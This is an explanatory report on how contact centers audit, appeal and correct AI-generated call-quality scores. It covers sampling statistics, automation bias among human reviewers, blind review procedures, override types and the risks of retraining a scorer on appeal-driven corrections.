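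The table shows the average amount that employees in each group collected per day, in local currency.

| | Company said "manager" | Company said "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| A manager produced the feedback | 10,489 | 9,994 |
| AI produced the feedback | 11,882 | 11,212 |

Overall, AI feedback raised collections by 12.9 percent compared with managers' feedback, while telling employees that the feedback came from AI lowered collections by 5.4 percent. When employees were told the true source in both cases, collections were still about 7 percent higher with AI feedback. In a survey, employees who believed AI had produced the feedback trusted it less and worried more about losing their jobs.

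The AI system may have done better because it was more thorough. Its emails identified about 24 mistakes on average, compared with 11 in the managers' emails, and offered more suggestions for each. Both covered five calls per employee per day, so the difference didn't come from the AI reviewing more calls. But every employee got highlighted passages and suggested wording, so the experiment can't show how much those explanations helped compared with a score alone.

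Tong and colleagues found that disclosure did less harm among employees who had been at the company longer, and they suggest that veterans get feedback from AI and novices get it from managers. This suggestion goes well beyond their evidence, since nobody in the experiment had worked there for more than seven months.

An average result can also hide losses for some workers. *The Implications of Artificial Intelligence Feedback for Worker Productivity* describes a large randomized experiment in which an AI supervisor raised the productivity of the lowest-ranked sales workers and lowered that of the highest-ranked.

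Agents in these experiments had little choice about getting the feedback, but in a 2026 field experiment at a US software company, they had to open a dashboard to see it. According to Market Business News, Abdulhalim and colleagues built a model for the study that predicts a customer's satisfaction rating from the transcript and from features such as interruptions and call length. One group of support agents got the company's usual coaching. Others could also look up daily feedback on their own predicted ratings, and some of them saw their team's average as well.

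Making the dashboard available had limited effect overall. Performance improved when agents chose to look at it, but less so when it compared them with their team. Agents who open a dashboard may differ from those who don't, for example by being keener to improve, so making everyone look might not produce the same gain.

The researchers also measured performance using the model's own predicted ratings, which agents may have learned to raise without making customers happier. Three of the researchers were current or former employees of the company. A company that tries such a dashboard should compare the predicted ratings with real customer surveys before concluding that the feedback improved service.

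## How reviewers choose and check automated scores

If a contact center had 200 agents who each took 40 calls a day, an automated scorer applying ten criteria per call would produce 80,000 answers a day. Singh and colleagues' annotators needed about half an hour per conversation. Checking a single answer is quicker, but if it took three minutes, a reviewer could check 120 answers in a six-hour day. Ten full-time reviewers would cover 1.5 percent of the day's answers.

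Companies used to score only a few calls. They can now score every call, but they check only a few of the scores, so the errors they find depend largely on how they choose which scores to check.

### Choosing which answers to check

| What the company checks | Errors it will probably find | Errors it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample | All kinds, in proportion to how common they are | Rare ones, unless the sample is large |
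| Low-confidence answers | Doubtful transcripts, unclear criteria | Confident errors |
| Scores near the pass mark | Single mistakes that change the result | Wrongly failed critical criteria, false passes on high scores |
| Scores that affect pay or discipline | The most harmful false fails | False passes |
| Sudden changes in scores | Effects of a model update or a faulty headset | Errors that never change, such as those caused by an accent |

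Checking low-confidence answers is efficient because scorers tend to be wrong more often on them. The failed fee criterion on the lost-card call had a confidence of only 0.62, so this rule might well have caught it. But a scorer can also be wrong with high confidence. If speech recognition had dropped the agent's sentence about the twelve pounds entirely, the transcript would have looked clean, with nothing in it to lower the scorer's confidence.

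Models also tend to overestimate their own accuracy. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) asked language models to estimate the probability that their exam answers were correct. On questions with images, all eight models were overconfident on average, and even Claude Sonnet 5's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10.1 points.

Checking scores near the pass mark would also have caught the lost-card call, which scored 75 against a pass mark of 80. If the fee criterion had been critical, though, the error would have done the most damage, reducing the score to zero, and reviewers following this rule would have skipped the call because its score was too far from the pass mark.

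A company should check any score before using it to cut someone's pay or discipline them. These checks, like agents' own appeals, mostly find false fails. A company that checks only low or disputed scores could therefore conclude that its scorer is too harsh, when the scorer is also missing real failures. Checking a random sample of scores can reveal both kinds of error.

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, developed a way to combine targeted and random checks. A person checks every answer below a confidence threshold, plus a small random share of the answers above it. Each error the person finds then moves the threshold:

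$$\text{change} = \begin{cases} +\eta\,(1-\gamma-\alpha)/\gamma & \text{if the error was above the threshold} \\ -\eta\,\alpha & \text{if it was below} \end{cases}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the share of confident answers that get a spot check, $\alpha$ is the share of all errors that the company is willing to let through unchecked, and $\eta$ sets the step size. With $\gamma$ at 5 percent and $\alpha$ at 10 percent, one confident error raises the threshold 170 times as far as one low-confidence error lowers it. Confident errors count for more because a 5 percent spot check finds only about one in 20 of them.

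Over many errors, the share that goes unchecked settles near the chosen 10 percent, however unreliable the confidence figures are. The method depends on the spot checks, because without them nobody would see an error above the threshold. It also assumes that the person checking is always right. Gibbs and his coauthors acknowledge that this is a simplification, and it is a large one for criteria such as empathy.

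### What a random sample can show

Suppose reviewers check 400 randomly chosen answers and find that 40 are wrong, an error rate of 10 percent. The usual 95 percent margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{400}} \approx 0.029$$

so the scorer's true error rate is probably between 7 and 13 percent. The margin is about the same for a center with 80,000 answers a day as for one with 8,000. The 400 answers should come from 400 different calls, because errors tend to cluster within a call.

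A sample with no errors doesn't prove that every answer is right. If 1 percent of answers were wrong, 300 random checks would still find no errors about 5 percent of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049. At the imagined center, a 1 percent error rate would mean 800 wrong answers a day.

The sample is less informative about false passes. In the earlier example of 1,000 calls, the scorer passed 860, five of them wrongly, and correctly failed 45. A random sample of 400 would include about 344 passes, perhaps two of them false. From those two, the company could conclude only that the scorer makes between about one and 18 false passes per 1,000 calls, which means it might be missing one real failure in 50 or more than one in four. If missed failures matter, as they do for legally required disclosures, the company needs a larger sample drawn only from the passes.

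Small groups are a similar problem. If 400 answers are split evenly over ten criteria, each criterion has only 40, and the margin of error for a criterion with a 10 percent error rate grows to about 9 points. If 5 percent of the calls come from agents with a particular accent, the sample contains about 20 answers from them, or about two per criterion. If six of those 20 are wrong, the true error rate for that group could be anywhere from 12 to 54 percent, so the company couldn't tell whether the scorer treats these agents slightly worse or several times worse than everyone else.

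The company-wide error rate could still look fine. If the scorer were wrong 30 percent of the time for that group and 9 percent for everyone else, the overall rate would be about 10 percent. To measure the group's error rate as precisely as the company's, reviewers would need to check about 400 of the group's answers.

When a company samples some groups more heavily, it has to weight each group by its real size before calculating an overall error rate. The same applies to targeted checks of low-confidence answers, because adding them to the random checks without weighting would overstate the scorer's overall error rate.

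Choi's team tested how much sampling by confidence level improves accuracy estimates. They repeatedly estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy on exam questions from samples of 200 answers. When they divided the answers into confidence bands and sampled each band in proportion to its size, the estimate was typically off by 2.46 points, slightly better than the 2.8 or so expected from a plain random sample of 200. Taking the same number of answers from every band was worse than either, with a typical error of 4.56 points, because most answers were in a few large bands that then got too few checks.

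If a company uses a second AI model to check the scorer, people still have to check a sample to find out how often the second model is wrong, and that can take as much work as checking the scorer directly. Choi's team tried 56 pairings of one model with another on text questions. Even under ideal conditions, only six would have needed fewer human checks than a plain random sample. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) reduced the number of human labels with a more elaborate statistical method, but its estimates were valid because people checked a random sample, not because the AI judges were accurate.

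### Why reviewers agree with the answer on the screen

These calculations assume that reviewers recognize the errors they see, which automation bias makes less likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information, and notes that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Anchoring is a related bias in which people stay too close to the first answer they see, whether it came from a machine or a person.

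The preview version of Amazon's scoring tool encourages both. When a manager asks for a suggestion, the software selects its recommended answer on the form, according to AWS. The manager can accept it with no further effort, but changing it means finding a reason to undo a choice that already looks finished.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested a similar design in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, an experiment with 410 people. Participants labeled the themes in excerpts from community conversations, with five people working on each excerpt. Some worked without AI suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's suggested labels as text or already highlighted on the form.

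| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's measured performance (F1) | 0.47 | 0.79 |

Full agreement was highest with the highlighted labels, at 38 percent. The F1 for text suggestions was 0.79. People who saw suggestions didn't work faster, but they felt more confident.

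The themes were open to interpretation, so some of GPT-4's labels may have been better than the ones people chose alone. But GPT-4's measured performance rose by 0.32 without any change in its labels. A company that calculates its scorer's accuracy from reviewed answers will probably get an inflated figure if the reviewers could see the scorer's answers. This also weakens Genesys' safeguard of hiding AI answers on questions where accuracy is low, because the evaluations it uses to measure accuracy may be anchored to the AI answers while those are visible.

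Some errors are much easier to miss than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions, after planting errors in some of the figures. Participants caught 82 percent of simple slips, such as swapped digits, and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of errors that they had to apply the task's definitions to recognize. A call reviewer may likewise spot a misquoted amount easily but miss an error that depends on the wording of a criterion. For example, if the criterion requires the agent to disclose a fee before the customer agrees to pay, the reviewer may overlook an incorrect "yes" when the agent disclosed it afterward.

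Participants also rejected fewer of the AI's figures when they had to supply the correct figure themselves. This reduced both right and wrong corrections, so overall accuracy barely changed. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. People who were skeptical of AI rejected more correct figures than those who liked it, but were more accurate overall because they missed fewer errors.

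Recent experiments offer little evidence that explanations help reviewers reject wrong AI answers. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with AI advice that was right 75 percent of the time. They followed correct advice 74.6 percent of the time with an explanation and 69.9 percent without one. They rejected wrong advice 37.7 percent of the time with an explanation and 40.0 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations raised overall accuracy by about three percentage points, apparently because people deferred more to an AI that was usually right.

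Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from the photos alone and from the specifications alone. They rejected wrong advice less often, 35.8 percent of the time instead of 41.9 percent. The extra detail had an effect mainly when the two assessments agreed, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement didn't make the AI more likely to be right. Telling reviewers that three runs of a scorer gave the same answer could persuade them in the same way.

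Explanations can also make people less likely to check all the evidence. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 208 people chose whether to accept an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Explanations had no significant effect on how often people accepted wrong verdicts. But 83 percent of those without an explanation opened all the evidence, compared with 55 percent of those given one kind of explanation and 57 percent of those given another.

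Nearly all of Warren's participants opened at least some of the evidence, probably in part because it was on the same screen. For call reviewers, the evidence is the recording, which is also easy to open from Kore.ai's screen. But according to *AI-Assisted Manual Audit*, the screen shows the AI's result beside the reviewer's choices and offers an AI overview so that supervisors can assess a call without reading the full transcript.

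Most participants in these experiments were paid online workers with little stake in the result. Of the studies reviewed in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not, and the evidence for it was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, automation bias in its purest form occurred about 7 percent of the time. Time pressure didn't make it more frequent but seemed to make the resulting errors worse. Experienced reviewers may therefore resist wrong answers better than Schroeder's participants did, though a supervisor with 120 answers to check by the end of the day has less reason to be careful than a pathologist.

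### Checking one answer

A sound check keeps the AI's answer out of sight until the reviewer has made up their mind:

1. The reviewer opens the call with the AI's answer, reasoning and total score hidden.
2. They listen to the recording, using the transcript only to find their way around. If the criterion depends on the customer's account, they look at that too.
3. They choose an answer and note the time of the passage that supports it. If the answer is that the agent never did something, they listen to every part of the call where it could have happened.
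4. The software reveals the AI's answer and evidence quote.
5. If the answers differ, the reviewer listens again to the passages behind both and records the cause, such as misheard words, a confused speaker, a missing record, an unclear criterion or the reviewer's own mistake.
6. If the criterion can reasonably be read in two ways, the reviewer sends it to a calibration session.

On the lost-card call, the reviewer would hear "twelve pounds", answer "yes" and note the time, 4 minutes 12 seconds. They would then see the scorer's "no" and the garbled quote, and record misheard words as the cause of the disagreement.

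Noting a time for every answer, not just for disagreements, also keeps the effort of agreeing and correcting equal. Beck's results suggest that reviewers will make fewer corrections if only corrections require extra work.

There is some experimental support for having reviewers answer before they see the AI's score. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries of product reviews, found that the summaries influenced people most when they came first. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who disagreed with an AI switched to its answer 81.8 percent of the time when they had little confidence in their own, and 35.9 percent when they had a lot. Those figures come from only 27 participants, but they suggest that answering first protects reviewers who have listened carefully more than those who have guessed.

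But answering first doesn't guarantee a better result. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered difficult questions on law, medicine and an invented language, then questioned an AI model and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, still below the model's own 75 percent. Reading the model's arguments for both possible answers helped when the model was wrong, but not overall. People can also anchor on their own first answer. The pathologists were reluctant to accept AI suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the AI was right. In the fifth step, the reviewer therefore returns to the recording instead of automatically accepting either answer.

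Blind checking is slow because the reviewer can't jump to the passage the scorer cited. A company can reserve the full procedure for its random sample and for scores with serious consequences. For other checks, the software could open the recording at the relevant passage without showing the scorer's answer. This saves time, but the reviewer could miss a fee that the agent disclosed elsewhere in the call.

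In a calibration session, evaluators score the same few calls and settle their differences. They should score the calls without seeing the AI's answers, and submit their own before the meeting, where the most senior person's opinion may anchor everyone else. At the meeting, they play the passages on which they disagreed and work out whether someone misheard or whether they read the criterion differently. If they read it differently, they should rewrite the instructions for both people and software, because settling one call won't prevent the same dispute next week. If evaluators still disagree after the rewrite, the company shouldn't use the criterion to set anyone's pay.

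### When review makes scores worse

Human reviewers also disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier scores, as the Dutch raters of triage calls did. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), two people graded the exams of 570 computer-science students and differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35. The best automated grader had an average error of 1.64 points, but it was the best of 171 configurations, and selecting it that way makes its error look smaller than it is.

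People can also trust an AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. Participants in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) sometimes replaced advice they knew was 85 percent accurate with answers of their own that were right only about 25 percent of the time.

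The used-car experiment shows how this can affect accuracy. The table gives the share of all decisions, averaged over the four versions of the advice.

| | Person followed the AI | Person overrode the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 54.2% | 20.8% |
| AI was wrong | 15.3% | 9.7% |

People fixed 9.7 percent of the decisions and spoiled 20.8 percent, so they ended up at about 64 percent accuracy when following the AI every time would have given them 75. They weren't car dealers, and a trained evaluator with a recording should do better. But the more accurate the scorer is, the more correct answers there are to spoil. If the scorer is right a share $a$ of the time, and a reviewer catches a share $c$ of its errors and wrongly changes a share $w$ of its correct answers, review helps only if

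$$(1-a)\,c > a\,w$$

If an automated scorer is 90 percent accurate and a reviewer corrects half of its errors, the review improves overall accuracy only if the reviewer wrongly changes fewer than 5.6 percent of the correct scores. If the scorer is 98 percent accurate, the limit is about 1 percent.

This is a good argument against having people review everything, but a weaker one against having them review only the fails. In the 1,000-call example, a reviewer might catch half of the errors and wrongly change 2 percent of the correct answers. Reviewing all 140 fails would then correct about 47 of the 95 false ones and overturn about one of the 45 real ones. Reviewing all 860 passes would correct two or three of the five false ones, but turn about 17 correct passes into false fails.

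The company should therefore correct mistaken fails after a careful check, but use random checks of passes mainly to measure the automated scorer's accuracy. If a reviewer thinks a pass should have been a fail, a second person who has seen neither the automated score nor the reviewer's should score the call before the agent loses any points.

### Measuring whether review adds accuracy

Products more often count reviews than check their quality. AWS's *Amazon Connect now provides metrics on completion of agent performance evaluations* (2025) describes a dashboard that shows whether managers have completed the required number of evaluations, such as five per agent per month, and how scoring patterns differ between managers. A difference may mean that one manager is unusually strict or that one has a weaker team. On this dashboard, a manager who accepted every AI answer without listening would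 look productive and consistent.

Double-blind scoring is a better test. Two people score the same random calls, and neither sees the other's answers or the AI's. A third person settles the disagreements, as in the AI-judge checks described in *HAS-Bench* (2026). Singh's team sent conversations with high disagreement to a fourth, senior annotator instead of taking a majority vote. The company then compares the settled answers with the AI's original answers and with the answers after ordinary review by someone else. If the reviewed answers are no closer to the settled ones than the AI's were, the review isn't improving accuracy. The four counts from the used-car table will show whether reviewers are missing errors or changing correct answers to wrong ones.

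Double-blind scoring is expensive, and it finds few errors if the scorer is good. Seeded errors are a cheaper way to test whether reviewers are paying attention. The company takes calls with settled answers, makes some of the answers wrong, and mixes the calls into the reviewers' normal work, as Beck's team did with the emissions figures. The seeds should include both false passes and false fails, and misapplied criteria as well as obvious slips, since Beck's participants were much better at catching slips. Some answers must be left unaltered, or a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect result.

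Reviewers should know that the company runs such tests, but not which answers it has altered. The altered scores must never reach an agent's record. The results are too imprecise to distinguish between reviewers with similar catch rates. For example, someone who catches 35 of 50 seeded errors has a catch rate of 70 percent, give or take 13 points.

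## How agents appeal and how scores are overridden

A reviewer checking a sample of scores has to guess which answers are wrong, but the agent on the lost-card call remembers telling the customer about the twelve pounds. An appeal, her formal request for someone to look at the score again, can direct a reviewer straight to the mistake. It helps her only if she can make it without much risk and if everything the wrong score affected is also corrected.

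### From the notice to the decision

Before agents can appeal a score, they have to know it exists. Amazon's product emails agents or gives them a task when an evaluation is ready. Since March 2025, they can also confirm in the software that they have reviewed it, according to AWS's *Amazon Connect Contact Lens now enables you to capture agent acknowledgements* (2025). In the announcement's sample note, an agent has "reviewed and accepted" feedback about empathy. But an agent can review feedback without accepting it, and a company that treats every acknowledgement as agreement will have trouble taking later appeals seriously.

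The agent next needs the criterion with its instructions, the scorer's reason for the score, and the recording. Many agents don't have these. In *The Quality Intelligence Revolution*, a blog post from Cisco, which makes Webex, Tyagi writes that agents in many contact centers don't see their scores directly and dispute them by email or in conversation with a supervisor.

Then she has to state her grounds. In Dialpad's product, an agent selects the question, highlights part of the transcript or recording and adds a comment. On the lost-card call, she would mark 4 minutes 12 seconds and write "I say 'twelve pounds' here", and a reviewer could settle it in under a minute. A highlighted passage helps less when her argument depends on something outside the call, such as an identity check the phone menu had already done. The form should therefore let her choose from several grounds, including misheard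 words, a mix-up between speakers, a missing record and a criterion that didn't apply.

An appeal should also cover circumstances beyond the agent's control, because a score can be accurate and still unfair. *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace* (Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe, 2026) gives the example of an adviser at the British telecom company BT. The company measured how closely he kept to his schedule, and his figure fell whenever a customer kept him on the line too long. A recording of the call would not help him appeal on accuracy, because the figure was correct.

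The person who decides an appeal should not have given or confirmed the original score, and should listen to the call before looking at the scorer's answer. They should give a reason that the agent can check. "Appeal granted: the recording has 'twelve pounds' at 4:12 and the transcript is wrong" is enough. Someone then has to correct the record, which takes more work than deciding the appeal.

Real products omit some of these steps or leave them to the company. AWS's *Amazon Connect launches an appeals workflow for agent performance evaluations* (2026) describes the process Amazon added in February 2026. Agents appeal inside the software and give their reasons. In AWS's example, an agent with a low score for active listening cites moments when they acknowledged the customer's problem. Managers designated by the company get an email and resolve the appeal, and managers can track which appeals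 are still open. The software would work the same way whether the company designated a quality team with no stake in the result or the supervisor who gave the score.

Dialpad's *Scorecard Dispute Management* gives agents 30 days to accept or dispute a grade. If they do nothing, the system accepts it for them. A dispute goes back to the person who submitted the original grade, who can raise, keep or lower it. The agent can't dispute the grade again after that. The feature is still in an early-adopter program and covers voice calls but not chats.

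Kore.ai's *Understanding Views and Permissions* describes a third design, in which a dispute can go through as many rounds as the company allows. The reviewer sees the disputed criteria and the comments from every earlier round. But the dispute process begins only after a person has audited the call. If a company using this design lets purely automated scores affect pay, it needs another way for agents to challenge them.

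### What makes agents hesitate

Dialpad gives agents 30 days to appeal, which is plenty of time to remember a call and listen to it again. After that, a score counts as accepted, even if the agent never saw it because they were ill or had hundreds of scores to read. A deadline is reasonable, since the company needs to close its books at some point, but "no appeal received" would be a more accurate label than "accepted". The reviewer needs a deadline too. If the bank calculates bonuses on the first of the month, an appeal that takes six weeks comes too late unless payroll can add the money afterward.

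The risk of a lower grade matters more on scaled criteria than on yes-or-no ones. An agent who has already failed a yes-or-no criterion has nothing to lose by appealing, unless the grader can also change answers that she didn't dispute. On a five-point scale, an agent who got a 3 for empathy and thinks she deserved a 4 could end up with a 2. The rule will discourage frivolous appeals, but also good ones on subjective criteria, where the result depends most on who the grader is.

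There is a case for letting an appeal lower an agent's score, because a grader who finds on review that the first grade was too generous should be able to say so. But the company can get most of that benefit by recording the lower grade in its accuracy statistics and leaving the agent's score unchanged.

Sending the appeal back to the original grader is quick, and it may work well for a slip such as a missed sentence. But if the disagreement is about judgment, the agent is asking the grader, who may also be her manager, to admit a mistake. More rounds don't help much if the same person decides each of them, so one round with a different reviewer is more useful than three with the original grader.

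None of the sources measured how each of these rules affects the number of appeals, but there is evidence that fear keeps workers from complaining. In *Angry callers, complex calls* (Isaacs, 2026), Sean O'Brady, who studies call centers at McMaster University in Canada, says that formal grievances have decreased in unionized centers with home working because workers worry about losing the right to it. The 34 call-center workers whom Dencik's team interviewed in Britain and Greece said that much depended on the individual supervisor, and one said that some supervisors were friendly and others misused their powers.

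Appealing also takes time, and companies measure agents' time closely. BT advisers told Dencik and colleagues that the company tracked how long they spent on calls, on follow-up work and waiting before they pressed "ready" for the next call. If an agent spends ten minutes between calls appealing a quality score and the system counts it as follow-up work, her productivity figures suffer. A company that wants appeals should give agents paid time for them and leave that time out of their productivity figures.

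### Four kinds of override

On the lost-card call, the bank could make four different changes and describe each of them as fixing the score.

| What the reviewer changes | Result on the lost-card call | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | The fee answer becomes "yes" and the total rises to 100 | Other calls with the same error keep their scores |
| The whole score | The total becomes 100, but the fee answer is still "no" | Reports still count a missed disclosure |
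| Whether the call counts | The call drops out of her average | She loses credit for a perfect call |
| The rule for all similar calls | The scorer must answer "cannot tell" if the line is unclear where a fee belongs | Old and new scores are no longer comparable |

Changing the single answer is right for this call because it fixes the mistake and lets the software recalculate the total. Typing in a new total is quicker, but it leaves the wrong answer on the form, where it conflicts with the new total. A manager who later looks up which agents fail to disclose fees will still find this agent listed.

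Excluding a call makes sense when nobody can score it fairly, for instance because the recording is missing or the call belonged to another agent. Exclusion is also the easiest kind of override to abuse. A supervisor can inflate the team's scores by excluding each agent's worst call every month.

A rule change is the only one of the four that helps agents who didn't appeal. When a reviewer finds that the scorer misread a criterion, other agents have probably lost points in the same way, and many of them won't know it. The company should find the affected calls and rescore them. Some scores may fall. It seems fair to accept increases automatically but have a person check each decrease, since those agents had already been told they passed. Rescoring also shouldn't overwrite answers that people have corrected. Amazon's product already protects evaluations submitted by a person in this way.

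### What a corrected score has to reach

Suppose the bank grants the appeal and raises the score from 75 to 100. Whether this matters to the agent depends on how the bank uses its scores. A worker at the outsourcing company Teleperformance in Greece told Dencik's team that bonuses there depended on productivity statistics and two evaluations a week. If the bank also evaluated two calls a week, the lost-card call would be one of eight that month. Say the other seven averaged 92 and the bank pays a bonus for an average of 90 or more.

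| Record | With the false fail | After a full correction |
|---|---|---|
| The call | 75, fail | 100, pass |
| Monthly average | 89.9 | 93.0 |
| Rank in a team of ten | 6th | 3rd |
| Bonus | None | Paid in arrears |
| Written warning for not disclosing a fee | On file | Withdrawn |

If the reviewer had excluded the call instead, the agent's average would have been 92.0. That is enough for the bonus in this example, but it could lower her place in the ranking.

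Overriding a score on the evaluation form doesn't necessarily correct it everywhere else. The agent's average may update automatically if the dashboard recalculates it, but payroll has probably already used the old figure. Tyagi describes how companies can send Webex scores to outside reporting tools such as Tableau, and any spreadsheet exported before the override will still contain the old score. The company has to know where its scores go before it can correct them, which is one reason to log every change.

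Raising one agent's score after an appeal can lower another agent's rank. If the bank gives a prize to the top three and a successful appeal moves an agent into that group, the colleague who was third drops to fourth. He did nothing wrong, so the bank should pay both of them and treat the extra prize as the cost of its own error.

The warning is the most serious item and the easiest to forget, because it is usually stored in a different system. If the bank later gave her a second warning and treated it as final because of the first, it has to reconsider the second as well. The bank should also check her old coaching notes, because a note telling her to disclose fees could affect her future scores if the scorer can see it.

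When software scores every call, an agent who takes 40 calls a day for 20 days has 800 scores a month. Correcting one of them from 75 to 100 raises her average by 0.03 points, so a single error barely affects her average, though a warning for one failed call hurts as much as before. But if speech recognition misses her fee disclosure on 80 of the 800 calls, her average falls by 2.5 points, and she would have to win 80 appeals to get them back. At ten minutes each, that is more than 13 hours of work. A right to appeal one call at a time is almost useless to an agent whose accent the software handles badly, and she needs the fourth kind of override.

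### Why appeals mostly raise scores

Agents have no reason to report points they didn't earn, so appeals correct false fails and leave nearly all false passes in place.

This makes the overturn rate, the share of appeals that end in a changed score, a poor measure of accuracy. The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 calls, in which the scorer failed 140, 95 of them wrongly, and passed five that should have failed. It assumes that reviewers always decide correctly.

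| Which fails agents appeal | Appeals | Overturned | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 140 | 95 | 68% |
| 40% of the false ones and 20% of the real ones | 47 | 38 | 81% |
| 20% of the false ones and none of the real ones | 19 | 19 | 100% |

The scorer is the same in every row and gets 10 percent of all answers wrong. The last row, where agents appeal only when they are certain, has the highest overturn rate and the most remaining false fails. A manager might conclude from a 100 percent overturn rate that the scorer was hopeless, or from only 19 appeals in 1,000 calls that it was nearly perfect.

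A low appeal rate can mean that the scores are good, or that agents never see them, don't know they can appeal, have no money at stake or are afraid of their supervisor. A high rate can come from a bad scorer, a large bonus, an easy appeal form or a new criterion that nobody has explained. Tyagi says that disputes drop when agents can see a justification linked to the transcript, because the evidence is visible. That is plausible, but a convincing explanation of a wrong score could also reduce disputes, so the drop doesn't show that scoring has improved.

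Appeals are more informative when combined with a random check. If the company estimates from the random check that there are about 95 false fails per 1,000 calls, and agents successfully appeal 38, then appeals catch about 40 percent of them. The company can calculate this for each team if it has checked enough calls. If a team's agents appeal a much smaller share of their false fails than other agents do, they may be reluctant to challenge their supervisor.

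Employers worry that appeals inflate scores, and this can happen even when every appeal is justified. Suppose an AI scorer checks 1,000 calls, 950 of which met the criterion, and makes 20 false fails and 20 false passes. The errors cancel out, so its pass rate is correct at 95 percent. If agents then successfully appeal 15 of the false fails, the share of calls scored correctly rises from 96 to 97.5 percent. But the pass rate becomes 96.5 percent, which is too high.

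The company should still grant valid appeals. To correct the team's reported average, it can use its random sample to estimate how many false passes the appeals missed, then adjust the average without lowering anyone's score. It should also be careful when comparing human and AI agents, because Kore.ai's dispute process applies only to human agents. Appeals therefore raise the human scores while the AI agents' false fails stay on record.

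Reviewers can also grant appeals too easily, especially if their own bonus depends on the team's average score. To catch this, a second person can check a random sample of granted appeals.

Cost is the other common objection. A center with 200 agents who each take 800 calls a month handles 160,000 calls. If each agent appeals twice a month and each appeal takes 15 minutes, reviewers need 100 hours a month, less than one full-time job. If agents appeal 1 percent of all calls, reviewers need 400 hours, or about two and a half full-time jobs. The cost depends heavily on how many calls the scorer wrongly fails, so a company that finds appeals too expensive may do better to fix the scorer than to restrict appeals.

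AI could also lead agents to file more appeals, and longer ones. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reports that British public bodies are struggling with complaints drafted with chatbots, one of them about 200 pages long. Some of these bodies are considering word limits, or forms instead of a blank text box. A form that asks for the criterion, the moment in the recording and a sentence or two of explanation would suit most score appeals anyway.

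### Training the scorer on corrections

Each override is evidence of where the scorer goes wrong, so it should be used for more than correcting one score. According to Tyagi, Webex automatically retrains its model on supervisors' corrections once enough have accumulated. Each company has its own trained model, which is supposed to move closer to that company's standards over time.

Retraining of this kind usually means showing the model the transcript with the corrected answer and adjusting the model until it is more likely to give that answer. This works well when the scorer misapplies the criterion. If supervisors keep changing "no" to "yes" for agents who say "of course" and start helping, the model can learn to count such replies as readiness to help.

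Training the model on the corrected score for the lost-card call would teach it that an agent can disclose a fee without mentioning one, because the correct answer is "yes" but the transcript still reads "that's well found for the courier". The bank should correct the transcript before using the call for training, or leave the call out. The same applies to any correction that relies on information the scorer doesn't have, such as the customer's account. This is another reason for reviewers to record the cause of each error.

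The selection effect also biases training. In the second row of the table above, appeals produced 38 corrections from "no" to "yes" and none in the other direction. A model trained mainly on such corrections will learn to pass more calls. Agents will then appeal less, but this doesn't show that scoring has improved, since a scorer that passed everyone would get no appeals. Adding answers from the random sample to the training data helps, including those the reviewer confirmed, because they give the model examples of real fails.

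A lenient supervisor poses a similar danger. If one supervisor makes half of all the corrections and never fails anyone on empathy, the model will learn that leniency and apply it to every team. Tyagi describes retraining as narrowing the gap between AI and human judgment, but people's judgments differ, and the supervisors who override most often aren't necessarily the best judges.

Three precautions deal with most of this:

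- A second person, who hasn't seen the first correction, scores the call before it goes into the training data. If the two disagree, the criterion probably needs rewriting, and more training won't help.
- The company keeps its fixed set of already scored calls out of the training data, and tries each new version on that set before release.
- Each version has a number and a start date, and the company can go back to the previous one.

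The test has to count false fails and false passes separately. Suppose the test set has 200 calls on which the agent met the criterion and 100 on which the agent didn't. The old version wrongly fails 20 and wrongly passes 10, while the new one wrongly fails 5 and wrongly passes 22. The new version makes 27 errors instead of 30, but it misses more than twice as many real failures. Automatic retraining is risky if nobody checks both counts before the new model goes live.

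Version numbers also protect past scores. A retrained scorer might give a March call a different score in June. If the dashboard rescores old calls without notice, an agent's average for a quarter can change after the company has paid bonuses on it, and neither she nor her manager will know why. A new version should apply only to new calls, unless the company decides to rescore old ones and tells the agents.

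### Whether agents feel better about scores they can challenge

The best evidence from call centers comes from a British survey and interviews that Social Europe published. In the survey, 81.3 percent of agents in telecoms and finance were under constant voice recording. This typically included sentiment analysis, software that rates the emotional tone of a conversation. Such scores could affect 40 percent of variable pay, the part of the wage that depends on performance.

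The interviews suggested that a manager's ability to correct the AI's mistakes was a key factor in how fair employees thought the system was. Workers appeared less negative about the software where they could challenge scores more easily. The researchers give no figures for this difference, and the ability to challenge scores may not be the cause, since centers that allow it may also have better managers or a stronger union.

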